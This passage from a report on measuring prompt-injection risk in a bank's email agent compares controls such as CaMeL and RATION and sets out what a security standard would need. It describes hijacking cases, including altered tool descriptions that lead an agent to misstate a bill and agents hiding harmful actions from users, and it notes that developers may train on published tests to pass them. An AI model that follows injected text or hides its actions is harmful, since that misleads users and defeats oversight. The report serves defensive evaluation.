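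CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds a check for this case. Ordinary software records which tool or source produced each value. Before using a value in a sensitive field, such as a recipient's address, the software applies a written policy. For example, a policy that allows only addresses in the user's contacts blocks messages to any other address. The check doesn't depend on the model, which may still be fooled.

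For refunds, the bank could require the amount and the account number to come from its own ledger and never from the email. Someone has to write such a policy for every sensitive slot, and Hayum and colleagues doubt that most users would. Policies also help little with prose, because an injection that distorts a summary may break no rule that software can check.

How much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance depends heavily on the work. In Wang and colleagues' consumer apps, it stopped every attack but more than halved the task score. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, tested it alongside other controls on several benchmarks. The table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded, then the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked.

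| Control | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.7% / 80.7% | 53.7% / 68.3% | 62.5% / 86.0% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% / 29.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.4% / 34.5% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% / 68.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% |
| Progent | 31.1% / 77.1% | 2.2% / 6.7% | 7.1% / 80.9% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% / 67.5% | 5.4% / 36.7% | 9.2% / 73.1% |
| RATION | 16.5% / 80.4% | 1.4% / 63.3% | 0.0% / 83.6% |

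AgentDyn's tasks require an agent to revise its plan, which a program fixed in advance can't do, and CaMeL completed none of them. Progent, which had reduced usefulness only slightly in Ma and colleagues' tests, completed 6.7%. On DTap, a large benchmark covering 14 fields of work, CaMeL kept most of its usefulness but let 28.4% of attacks through. This may be partly because some of DTap's attacks arrive in tool descriptions.

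CaMeL might take little value from a bank's agent that handles duplicate fees by a fixed procedure, but it could remove most of the value of one that must handle whatever customers write in about. The officer can find out how much value the agent would lose only by running the bank's own correspondence through the restricted agent.

### RATION

Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, built RATION to limit what an agent does over a whole task. In their example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. The researchers borrowed the principle of basing access decisions on acceptable risk from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government.

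RATION works in three stages:

1. It sorts past requests into categories. For each category, it lists the tools the agent used and records how many tool calls, how many calls that changed something or contacted an outsider, and how many tokens the tasks took. The 95th percentile of each count becomes a threshold.
2. When a new request arrives, a language model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a recipient or a maximum amount.
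3. Ordinary software checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break a stated limit or use an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and asks the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

RATION counts calls and tokens and compares each count with a separate threshold. It doesn't estimate the chance of an attack or the dollars at stake, and it doesn't combine the counts into one score, so its output can't go into a risk register.

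It did well in the tests shown in the table, although its developers ran them. Results varied by sector. With GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, the attack success rate on DTap fell from 32.8% to 10.3% in finance but only from 48.5% to 39.4% in medicine. With four other models, between 33% and 45% of the medical attacks still succeeded, so the average across sectors is a poor guide for a hospital.

The researchers also let attackers who knew about RATION revise their text over as many as 200 runs per task. They tested this only on DTap's telecom tasks, where the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Every successful attack had altered a tool's description. In one, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89, followed a false rounding rule and told the user she owed $80. RATION checks tool calls, so it had nothing to block. When the researchers restored the trusted descriptions before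 each run, the rate fell to 1.2%.

The bank's agent would probably benefit less from RATION. Most of RATION's gain came from limits based on the user's request, and the bank's standing request to deal with each email specifies no recipient or amount. If the language model that sets the limits is given only this request, every email falls into one broad category with loose thresholds. If it is also given the email, the attacker can influence the limits. A single diverted refund may also take no more tool calls than a legitimate one. The bank would do better to write its own fixed rules and use RATION's counts to catch unusual bursts of activity.

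### What the limits leave to measure

The $40,000 figure is a limit on one incident. A daily ceiling of $10,000 would still allow $3.65 million of losses in a year if nobody noticed them. If the bank reran the 30-tester exercise on the restricted agent and again nobody succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be 9.5% per attacker. With 20 attackers of similar skill a year, each success costing the full $40,000, the expected loss would be at most $76,000. The limits on the agent make this estimate more trustworthy because they cap the loss per success, but the officer still has to test the success rate and guess the number of attackers.

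The limits also need testing. Engineers can send forbidden calls to the payment system and the account lookup without involving the model, and check that both reject them. This is ordinary software testing, and a pass is much stronger evidence than a clean result from a model because the same call should get the same answer every time.

People who approve actions are harder to test. Suppose the agent proposes 40,000 refunds a year, of which 2,000 exceed $200. If only those needed approval, an approver would see eight a day and could look at the account behind each one. If every refund needed approval, the approver would see 160 a day, which would take more than five hours at two minutes each. Nearly all would be genuine, so the approver would have little reason to keep reading closely.

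Hayum and colleagues argue, without measurements, that if an agent takes 50 actions and presents only three for approval, the person has only an illusion of oversight. The approver also needs accurate information. In the Gray Swan competition, hijacked agents often hid the harmful action from the user, so the approval screen should take the amount and account from the payment system, not from the agent's summary. The bank can measure the approver's attention by slipping improper refunds into the queue and counting how many the approver accepts.

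### Three to five nines

Princeton University researchers argue that agents working on their own in critical fields will probably need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and that no current agent comes close. They tested 14 models, repeating each task five times, and found that the models behaved inconsistently from run to run. Reliability also improved much more slowly than accuracy.

At 99.9% reliability, the bank's agent would mishandle 200 of its 200,000 emails a year, compared with two at 99.999%. By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is more than a year of the bank's mail.

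These figures measure failures that happen without an attacker. An agent could handle 99.999% of ordinary mail correctly and still obey one kind of hostile email every time, and an attacker would send only that kind. The officer therefore can't use a reliability score in place of an attack test.

The Princeton researchers take the idea of such targets from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers set stricter targets for failures with worse consequences. But they don't base the three to five nines on how much harm a failure would do. The bank might accept 200 wrong refunds a year, which would cost it up to $40,000 at no more than $200 each, but the same number of wrong drug doses would be intolerable in a hospital. The researchers themselves want thresholds to depend on the use, and accept moderate reliability where a person reviews the output before it takes effect.

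### Insurance

Insurers usually ask firms applying for ordinary cyber insurance about controls such as multi-factor login and backups. An insurer covering an agent could ask for its permissions, payment limits, logs and test reports, but would struggle to check the answers. In another post on the alliance's study, Clinton writes that there is no market of independent assessors large and competent enough to check them. Certificates such as AIUC-1 are an attempt to supply the evidence. If NIST publishes a standard, Wallsten and Oh Lam expect insurers to adopt it as an underwriting criterion and courts to use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

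The bank also has to find out what its existing policies exclude. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use optional standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Stolen money usually falls under crime or cyber policies instead. These often distinguish between theft by an intruder who breaks into a system and a payment by an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, with a lower limit for the second. A hijacked agent pays with its own valid credentials because an attacker's text redirected it, so an insurer could classify the loss either way. The bank should get the insurer's classification in writing before it needs to claim.

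Insurers normally set prices from the frequency and size of past claims. Here they have few claims, and the bank's own estimates differ by a factor of 26,000. An insurer can still offer cover by capping the payout, making the bank bear the first part of any loss, and keeping the policy short so it can change the price.

Shared models make this harder, because a trick that works on one bank's agent may work on many others. An insurer that covers 100 banks, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year, can plan for about one claim if the chances are independent. If the agents all fail together or not at all, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of facing 100 claims at once, so it needs far more capital. Clinton reports that nobody can observe how heavily critical sectors depend on the same few models, so an insurer can't tell which case it faces.

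For the restricted email agent, the bank could probably bear a $40,000 loss itself. Insurance makes more sense for leaks, where legal and notification costs have no such ceiling. Even with insurance, the bank would still have its duties to customers and regulators.

### The acceptance record

The officer can make a separate decision about each thing the agent can do. In the record below, whose figures are illustrative, she accepts the risk from small refunds, blocks access to other customers' data and refuses to let the agent send free-form replies.

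| Entry | What the bank records |
| --- | --- |
| System | Versions of the model, instructions, filters, tools and limits, with a stored copy of every setting the bank controls. |
| Claim | An attacker as skilled as the testers has at most a 9.5% chance of obtaining an improper refund (95% upper limit). |
| Evidence | 30 testers sent 100 emails each and none succeeded. With safeguards off, 11 succeeded. The tools refused every forbidden call. Approvers caught 18 of 20 planted refunds. |
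| Attacker assumed | Has a customer account and several addresses, and changes the attack after each reply. Can't see the bank's instructions or alter tool descriptions. |
| Largest loss | $40,000 in refunds before staff notice. |
| Refused | Free-form replies, because four of 30 testers got a false statement sent. The agent sends prewritten paragraphs, and staff send everything else. |
| Unknown | How many attackers will try each year. |
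| Owner | The head of customer operations, by name, with authority to switch the agent off. |
| Expiry | Six months after signature. |
| New test required | A new model version, tool or data source; a change to instructions, filters, permissions or limits; a successful attack on this agent or a similar one. |

The 11 successes with safeguards off show that the testers could carry out a successful attack. There were only four false statements, but the 95% upper limit is 28% per attacker. The Air Canada case also suggests that the bank would be held responsible for what its agent promised.

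The choice of six months is a judgement. The security chiefs in the alliance's study said that annual assessments couldn't keep up with systems that change between reviews, and the Princeton researchers found that newer models weren't always more reliable. A full human test after every small change would be too expensive, so the bank could run its static test set first and call the testers back if the results differ or the change affects what the agent can read or do. The supplier's contract should require notice of model changes, but the supplier may forget to give it, so the bank should also run the static set every week.

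The stored settings are for investigators. Clinton writes that organisations can't yet reliably reconstruct what an AI system knew or how they had configured it when it made a past decision. In its paper on the IT sector, the Internet Security Alliance (2026) wants organisations to keep a registry of their agents, and the bank could file the acceptance record there.

Clinton also notes that agents commonly keep their credentials and data connections after their purpose has ended. The bank can prevent this by issuing credentials that stop working on the expiry date, so the agent loses access to accounts and payments unless someone signs again.

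## What a standard measurement would have to specify

The bank itself chose the kind of attacker, the 100 emails, the 30 testers and the six-month expiry in its acceptance record. A second bank with a weaker agent could allow each tester only five emails, record a lower figure, and look safer to an examiner who compared the two records. A standard would settle these choices for every bank, or at least require each bank to state them in the same form.

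### What NIST asked and what it heard

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) devotes one of its five topics to assessment. NIST asked how to assess the security of a particular agent system and what information would help. It also asked what documentation a model's developer should give the companies that build on the model, and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. NIST listed nine questions that respondents with little time should answer first, including the one about assessing a particular system but not the one about developers' documentation.

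More than 930 organisations and individuals commented, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic, which described the gap most directly, argues that agents are becoming more secure but nobody has an agreed way to measure by how much. It says regulated deployers need a standard method they can apply to their own uses to make informed decisions about accepting the risk. A realistic assessment now takes "a bespoke engineering effort every time", it says, so organisations rarely do one, and the results are hard to compare. Anthropic sells models to these deployers, so it would gain from such a method. The Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, also asked for repeatable ways to measure resistance to prompt injection, and for attack tests in highly realistic production environments.

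Google called for benchmarks designed for agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Their topic index shows that JPMorgan Chase addressed all five topics, while a joint filing by the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute concentrated on the four other than assessment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the two associations wanted voluntary guidance that favours no particular technology, with "illustrative validation approaches" for banks to adapt. Worked examples would help a bank design a test, but two banks that adapted the same example differently still couldn't compare their results. ICBA, which represents US community banks, asked for "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings. Such constraints may suit a small bank better than a measurement it can't afford.

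In May, NIST published its own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. According to the abstract, they saw a role for government in guiding implementation, helping to share information and promoting standards. Their agreement doesn't show how many organisations have held back from adopting agents, since people who answer a request about security problems probably think those problems matter.

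CAISI planned to hold virtual workshops in April 2026 on the barriers to AI adoption in healthcare, financial services and education. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited applicants to describe, in a page or less, what had stopped their organisation from adopting AI for a common use. CAISI wanted examples of success as well as failure, and particularly wanted to hear from people who buy, evaluate and integrate AI systems. NIST doesn't appear to have published findings from the workshops by December. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Stevie Bergman, head of applied systems at CAISI, told a conference that adopters need a way to work out which system "is best for my use cases", and that CAISI could turn what it learns into papers and guidelines.

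### Nine things to settle

The bank's difficulties in testing its agent and using the results suggest what a standard would have to contain:

1. A common way to describe the deployment.
2. Named levels of attacker, each with an attempt budget.
3. Attacks that testers renew regularly and keep partly secret.
4. Rules for judging whether an attack succeeded.
5. A statement of uncertainty with every rate.
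6. A measure of how much useful work the agent still does.
7. Rules on who may run the test.
8. An expiry date.
9. A result that an officer can enter in a risk register.

Anthropic's reply offers a workable way to describe an agent. It divides the agent into the model, its tools, the harness and the execution environment, which sets the outer limits on what the agent can affect. A standard could require every published result to name the parts that the testers included. A developer could still publish a test of the model alone, but couldn't present it as a test of an agent.

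The description should also state what the system logs. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, told NIST that evaluators need to see how an agent invokes its tools and whether its controls work in real deployments. NIST's design principles for agent identity, published on 27 October, would help by giving every agent an identity traceable to whoever launched it and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

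### Defining attacker levels

Security evaluators already have a way to grade attackers. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, licensed laboratories evaluate products such as smart cards and firewalls. When a laboratory finds an attack that works, it adds up points for what the attack required. These are some of the values in version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation method:

| What the attack requires | Points |
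| --- | --- |
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, two months 7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential could carry out the attack. The next levels are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19) and "high" (20 to 24). Suppose a proficient attacker took a week to find an injection that works on the email agent, using public documents, an ordinary computer and unlimited emails. The attack would score 4, so the agent would fail at the lowest level. An attack that took an expert two months and some restricted information would score 16, and the laboratory couldn't certify the agent against attackers with moderate potential.

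The points would need revising for agents. An automated attacker can try in an afternoon what might take a person weeks, so a long search no longer shows that an attack is difficult. The points also don't include an attempt budget. A standard for agents would need two budgets, one for practice on a copy and one for attempts against the deployment, because an attacker who practises elsewhere may need only one email to the bank. The levels could look like this, although the numbers are illustrative:

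| Attacker | Knowledge and practice | Attempts against the deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunist | Copies published attacks, with no practice | 10 emails, without seeing replies |
| Fraudster | Has a customer account and reads public documents | 100 emails, revised after each reply |
| Specialist | Buys the same product and runs an automated attacker on it for a month | 100 emails, revised after each reply |

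The bank's 30 testers correspond to the fraudster, so their clean result gives no upper limit on the specialist's chance of success. If the record named the attacker level, an officer could see this from that one word.

### Keeping the attacks fresh

FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI learned from its own hijacking tests that testers must keep improving shared evaluations and adapt them to look for unknown weaknesses. A standard could publish some attacks, so that anyone can check how testers use and score them, and withhold the rest. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, splits its prompts this way in its AILuminate safety test, which launched with 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 hidden ones for the official score. If an agent stops 99% of the published attacks but only 90% of equally difficult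 withheld ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published set.

Test attacks are hard to keep secret when the model runs on someone else's computers. To test the email agent, the bank has to send each secret attack to its supplier's servers, and the supplier may keep a copy. The contract could forbid the supplier to keep or train on test material, but the bank would struggle to check whether it complied. It's safer to assume that an attack stays secret for only one round of testing, and to move it to the published set afterward.

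A fixed list of texts would defeat the purpose of testing adaptive attacks, but a standard could fix the number of rounds, the computing budget and what the attacker sees after each attempt. It would also have to exclude weak attackers. NIST has long solved a similar problem for laboratories that make physical measurements by selling reference materials with a certified composition. One is peanut butter, which a food laboratory can analyse to check its instruments.

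The equivalent for agents would be a reference agent built on an open-weight model, with its version and settings frozen. A team's results on the bank's agent would count only if the team had first achieved, say, 60% of a set of attacker goals against the reference agent. That threshold would have to rise as attack methods improved. Because a team could prepare specifically for the reference agent, some of the goals would have to stay secret too.

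### Judging success when the judge makes mistakes

For a payment, a standard could simply require that software check the ledger. For a leak or a false statement, it would need to say how accurate the judge must be. Suppose a language model judges the agent's replies. It catches a share *s* of real leaks and wrongly reports a share *f* of harmless replies. If the true leak rate is *p*, the rate it reports will be

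$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and rearranging gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a judge catches 80% of leaks and wrongly reports 2% of harmless replies as leaks, a reported rate of 3% means a true rate of about 1.3%, and about two-thirds of the reported leaks are false. A reported rate of 2% would be consistent with no leaks. Two banks with identical agents could therefore publish quite different rates if they used different judges.

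A standard could reduce the problem by providing a common set of records that people have already labelled. Every testing team would run its judge on this set and publish *s* and *f* with its results. The correction is only approximate, because a judge may make more mistakes on attacks unlike those in the set. People would therefore still have to check a sample from each test.

### Stating a result that an officer can use

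A standard should fix the confidence level, the method of calculation and what counts as one independent trial. Whatever the choices, establishing a low upper limit on the attackers' success rate would be expensive. If each trial is one human attacker and nobody succeeds, the bank needs 59 testers to bring the 95% upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. At $2,000 a tester, the second test would cost almost $600,000. Requiring a 1% limit from human testers would exclude most small banks, so the standard would have to accept results from automated attackers as well.

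Security and usefulness results should come from the same agent settings. Otherwise a supplier could test security with a strict filter and usefulness with a loose one, then publish two good scores that no single configuration achieved.

The payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, already specifies who may test and when. It requires firms that handle card data to run penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. For agents, "significant change" would have to include a new version of the model. The tester can be an employee but must be qualified and independent of those responsible for the system. A community bank could probably meet a similar rule for its own agent, but a supplier that uses test results to sell an agent should have to use an outside tester.

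The last requirement rules out some formats, such as letter grades. Suppose a B meant that a fraudster had a 1% to 10% chance of success. With 20 such attackers a year and a maximum loss of $40,000 each time, the expected annual loss for a B would range from $8,000 to $80,000. A grade helps a buyer shorten a list of products, but the risk officer needs the upper limit itself, along with the attacker level, the harm and the date.

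### How the candidates compare

Several bodies have published or started work that might fill the gap. The table compares each effort with the nine requirements. Drafts may change, so each entry applies only to the version or date shown.

| Candidate | Version or status | Requirements it helps with | Main gap for the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Judging success, uncertainty | Covers automated benchmarks only |
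| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Draft, August 2026 | Describing the deployment, usefulness | Each organisation designs its own test |
| NIST control overlays | No agent draft by 20 October 2026 | Describing the deployment | Will list controls, not measure how well they work |
| NIST testbed | Launched July 2026 | Secret tests, independent testers | Evaluates models' performance, not the bank's agent |
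| OWASP's scoring system for agents (AIVSS) | Draft 0.5, 2025 | A form that fits a risk register | Includes no measured success rate |
| AIUC-1 | Launched July 2025 | Independent testers, renewed tests, expiry | The certificate gives no comparable rate |
| MLCommons AILuminate and its jailbreak test | 2024 and October 2025 | Secret tests, judging success | Tests models against users, not agents against outside text |
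| ETSI EN 304 223 | Early 2026 | Independent testers | Sets no attacker level or unit |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Independent auditors, expiry | Certifies how an organisation manages AI, not an agent |
| European standards for the AI Act | Missed their 2025 deadline | Could cover several once finished | Cybersecurity standard still in draft in 2025 |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, one of two NIST drafts on the problem. AI 800-2 covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. Deployers are part of its intended audience, and it covers agents as well as models. But NIST presents automated benchmarks as only one type of evaluation, useful when time, expertise or money is short, and expects to write guidelines for other types later.

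NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. The organisation decides what it wants to know, then runs "Events" that produce data about it. For one event, the bank could simulate a day of customer mail that includes attacks, and measure both improper refunds and complaints resolved. The method suits an unusual deployment much better than a public benchmark does, but another bank could follow the same four stages and choose a different attacker, budget and success rule.

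ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's testbed evaluates models with test data that NIST withholds. The same approach could keep the attacks used in an injection test secret. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a broader NIST programme with three priorities: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Any of these could eventually lead to a common measure, but protocols and identity rules concern how to build agents rather than how to measure their risk.

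OWASP's scoring system produces a number of the kind security teams already use. In the 2025 draft, an assessor takes a flaw's ordinary severity score, out of 10, and rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tool use and memory, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The final score is the average of the severity score and the sum of the ten ratings, adjusted for whether anyone is known to exploit the flaw. A flaw rated 9 in an agent whose features total 3 therefore scores 6 before the adjustment, so a system meant to account for the added risks of agents can make a flaw look less serious. The formula also leaves out how often attacks succeed.

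AIUC-1, a certificate for agents from a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to what the bank needs. An outside auditor checks the agent's controls, third parties test its resistance to attack every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year. The certificate shows only that the product met the requirements, so if the supplier has one, the bank should ask for the test report behind it, which may give the attacks tried and the settings used. The company arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to want accurate tests, but it also gains from issuing more certificates.

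The European work could have the greatest legal effect. Once the European Commission lists a standard under the AI Act, a provider that follows it can presume that its high-risk system meets the requirements the standard covers, including those on cybersecurity. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards bodies were late.

In the versions compared here, none of the candidates specifies how to measure a success rate so that two banks would do it the same way. Together, though, they cover much of the list. A bank could take its reporting practices from AI 800-2, its event design from the TEVV-Athlon draft, and its testing schedule from AIUC-1. It would still have to define its own attacker levels, attempt budgets and unit.

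### Why no measure has settled

People can agree on how to report attempts, successes and attacker levels even though attacks change. The card industry agreed on who should do penetration testing and how often, although penetration testers also face attackers who invent new methods. Changing attacks, and developers' ability to train on any public test, mainly explain why a score goes out of date.

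Standards work is also slow. Jesse Dunietz, who leads on AI standards policy at NIST, told the same conference as Bergman that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" measuring older predictive systems. Most organisations still use those systems, so the people who write standards can't drop them to focus on agents. Anthropic suggests in its reply that industry-led bodies could move faster, citing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, which spread through the industry within months of its release in late 2024. But companies benefit immediately from adopting a connection protocol, while adopting a security measurement may require them to publish a bad result.

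The differences between deployments are harder to overcome. Anthropic considers the model's robustness and attack-detecting classifiers fairly easy to evaluate in a standard way, but thinks controls in the finished product are much harder. It therefore wants NIST to focus its model-level work on measurement, and to take on product-level standards only if it can keep up with the products. NIST would probably produce results sooner if it followed that advice, but a better measure of models would leave the bank with much the same problem it had with system cards. The bank would benefit more from Anthropic's other proposal, which calls for reusable test environments where evaluators can quickly set up realistic deployments and run known and new attacks against them.

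The knowledge needed for a good test is also split between companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works with NIST, told GovCIO Media that developers probably know how to measure systems reasonably well compared with many deployers, even if they don't know every eventual use. A bank knows what a harmful refund looks like but can't inspect its supplier's model. For example, some of Anthropic's classifiers work on the model's internal activity, which customers can't see. CAISI has tested several Claude models before release, but only because Anthropic volunteered them, and an ordinary bank has no such arrangement.

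Finally, nobody has to publish a result for a finished agent. If one supplier reports that fraudsters succeed 8% of the time and its rivals report nothing, buyers may well choose a rival. Suppliers do have good reason to keep some details private, as NIST recognises in its question about risky disclosures, because a working attack text or a filter's exact settings would help an attacker. A success rate reported with its budget and attacker level would help much less, so security is a weak reason to withhold it.

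Access and publication are probably the biggest obstacles, because better research won't remove them. A regulator could remove them, and so could large customers if they jointly refused to buy agents that came without the right to test them and a test result in a common format. In its reply, Anthropic accepts that measurement could become part of regulatory frameworks "where appropriate", but it opposes detailed technical mandates.

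### Would developers learn to pass the test?

Any standard gives developers a reason to raise their score in the easiest way. They could train on the published attacks, choose settings that do well in the test, or drop features that the testers try to exploit. An agent could therefore pass every year and still be vulnerable to attacks that the test doesn't include.

This problem has occurred under Common Criteria. In 2017, researchers found that a widely used code library in Infineon's security chips generated weak encryption keys. Laboratories had followed the scheme and certified many of these chips to high levels without finding the weakness. Estonia had issued identity cards containing the chips and had to suspend the security certificates on more than 700,000 cards.

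Penetration-testing schemes reduce the problem by letting the tester choose the attacks, so a bank that has seen last year's attacks can't be sure it will face the same ones this year. PCI DSS requires a documented testing method and a qualified tester, and the UK government approves companies to test public bodies under a scheme called CHECK. The drawback is that results depend on who does the testing, and a firm that chooses and pays its own testers may prefer lenient ones. A reference agent would partly address this, because a team that couldn't break it wouldn't be allowed to report a clean result on any other agent.

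A standard could therefore combine a fixed part, which makes results comparable, with an open part, where testers try whatever they like. The officer should treat a good result in the fixed part as a minimum. If an agent did well in the fixed part but badly in the open part, she would have reason to suspect that its developer had prepared for the test.

### Would a standard freeze one design?

TechNet warned NIST that rigid or early mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the risk comes from the standards process itself, and use agent identity as their example. Several companies each want NIST to build on their own approach, and everyone else would have to work with whichever one NIST chose. A voluntary standard wouldn't help much, because government buyers would probably start to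 require it.

This is a strong argument against a standard that prescribes how suppliers build an agent, but a weaker one against a standard that only measures what attackers achieve. A test of whether a stranger can obtain a payment applies equally to a specially trained model, a filter and a payment system with a fixed list of recipients. TechNet itself prefers standards based on performance, and points to aviation, where regulators set outcomes according to risk and let manufacturers decide how to reach them. But aviation regulators deal mostly with accidental failures and have long safety records to draw on, whereas prompt injection is deliberate and has no long record.

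Even a measure of outcomes can favour one design over another. Suppose one agent relies on a well-trained model and another on a payment system that accepts only known accounts. If 30 attackers fail against both, the formula gives each agent the same 9.5% upper limit. An engineer who reads the payment system's code and tests its rules has much better evidence about the second agent than the attack tests provide. A fair standard would let the supplier prove a fixed restriction by inspection and use attack tests for everything else. The higher levels of Common Criteria already require evaluators to examine the design and source code as well as attack the product.

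Cost could also narrow the choice of designs. A Common Criteria evaluation can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an agent's supplier may change the model several times in that period. ACT, which represents app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other filing that raised the issue directly, and they don't yet consider it a major problem because so many companies supply parts of agents.

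The smart-card industry saves money by evaluating a chip once and reusing the results for every application that runs on it. An agent supplier could similarly pay for a thorough test of a typical bank deployment, and each bank could test only its own changes. This would work well for payment limits and account permissions, which behave the same way at every bank. It would work less well for the model, because rewriting its standing instructions may change how it responds to an attack. A community bank might therefore save money by keeping the supplier's tested instructions, even if they don't suit its customers perfectly.
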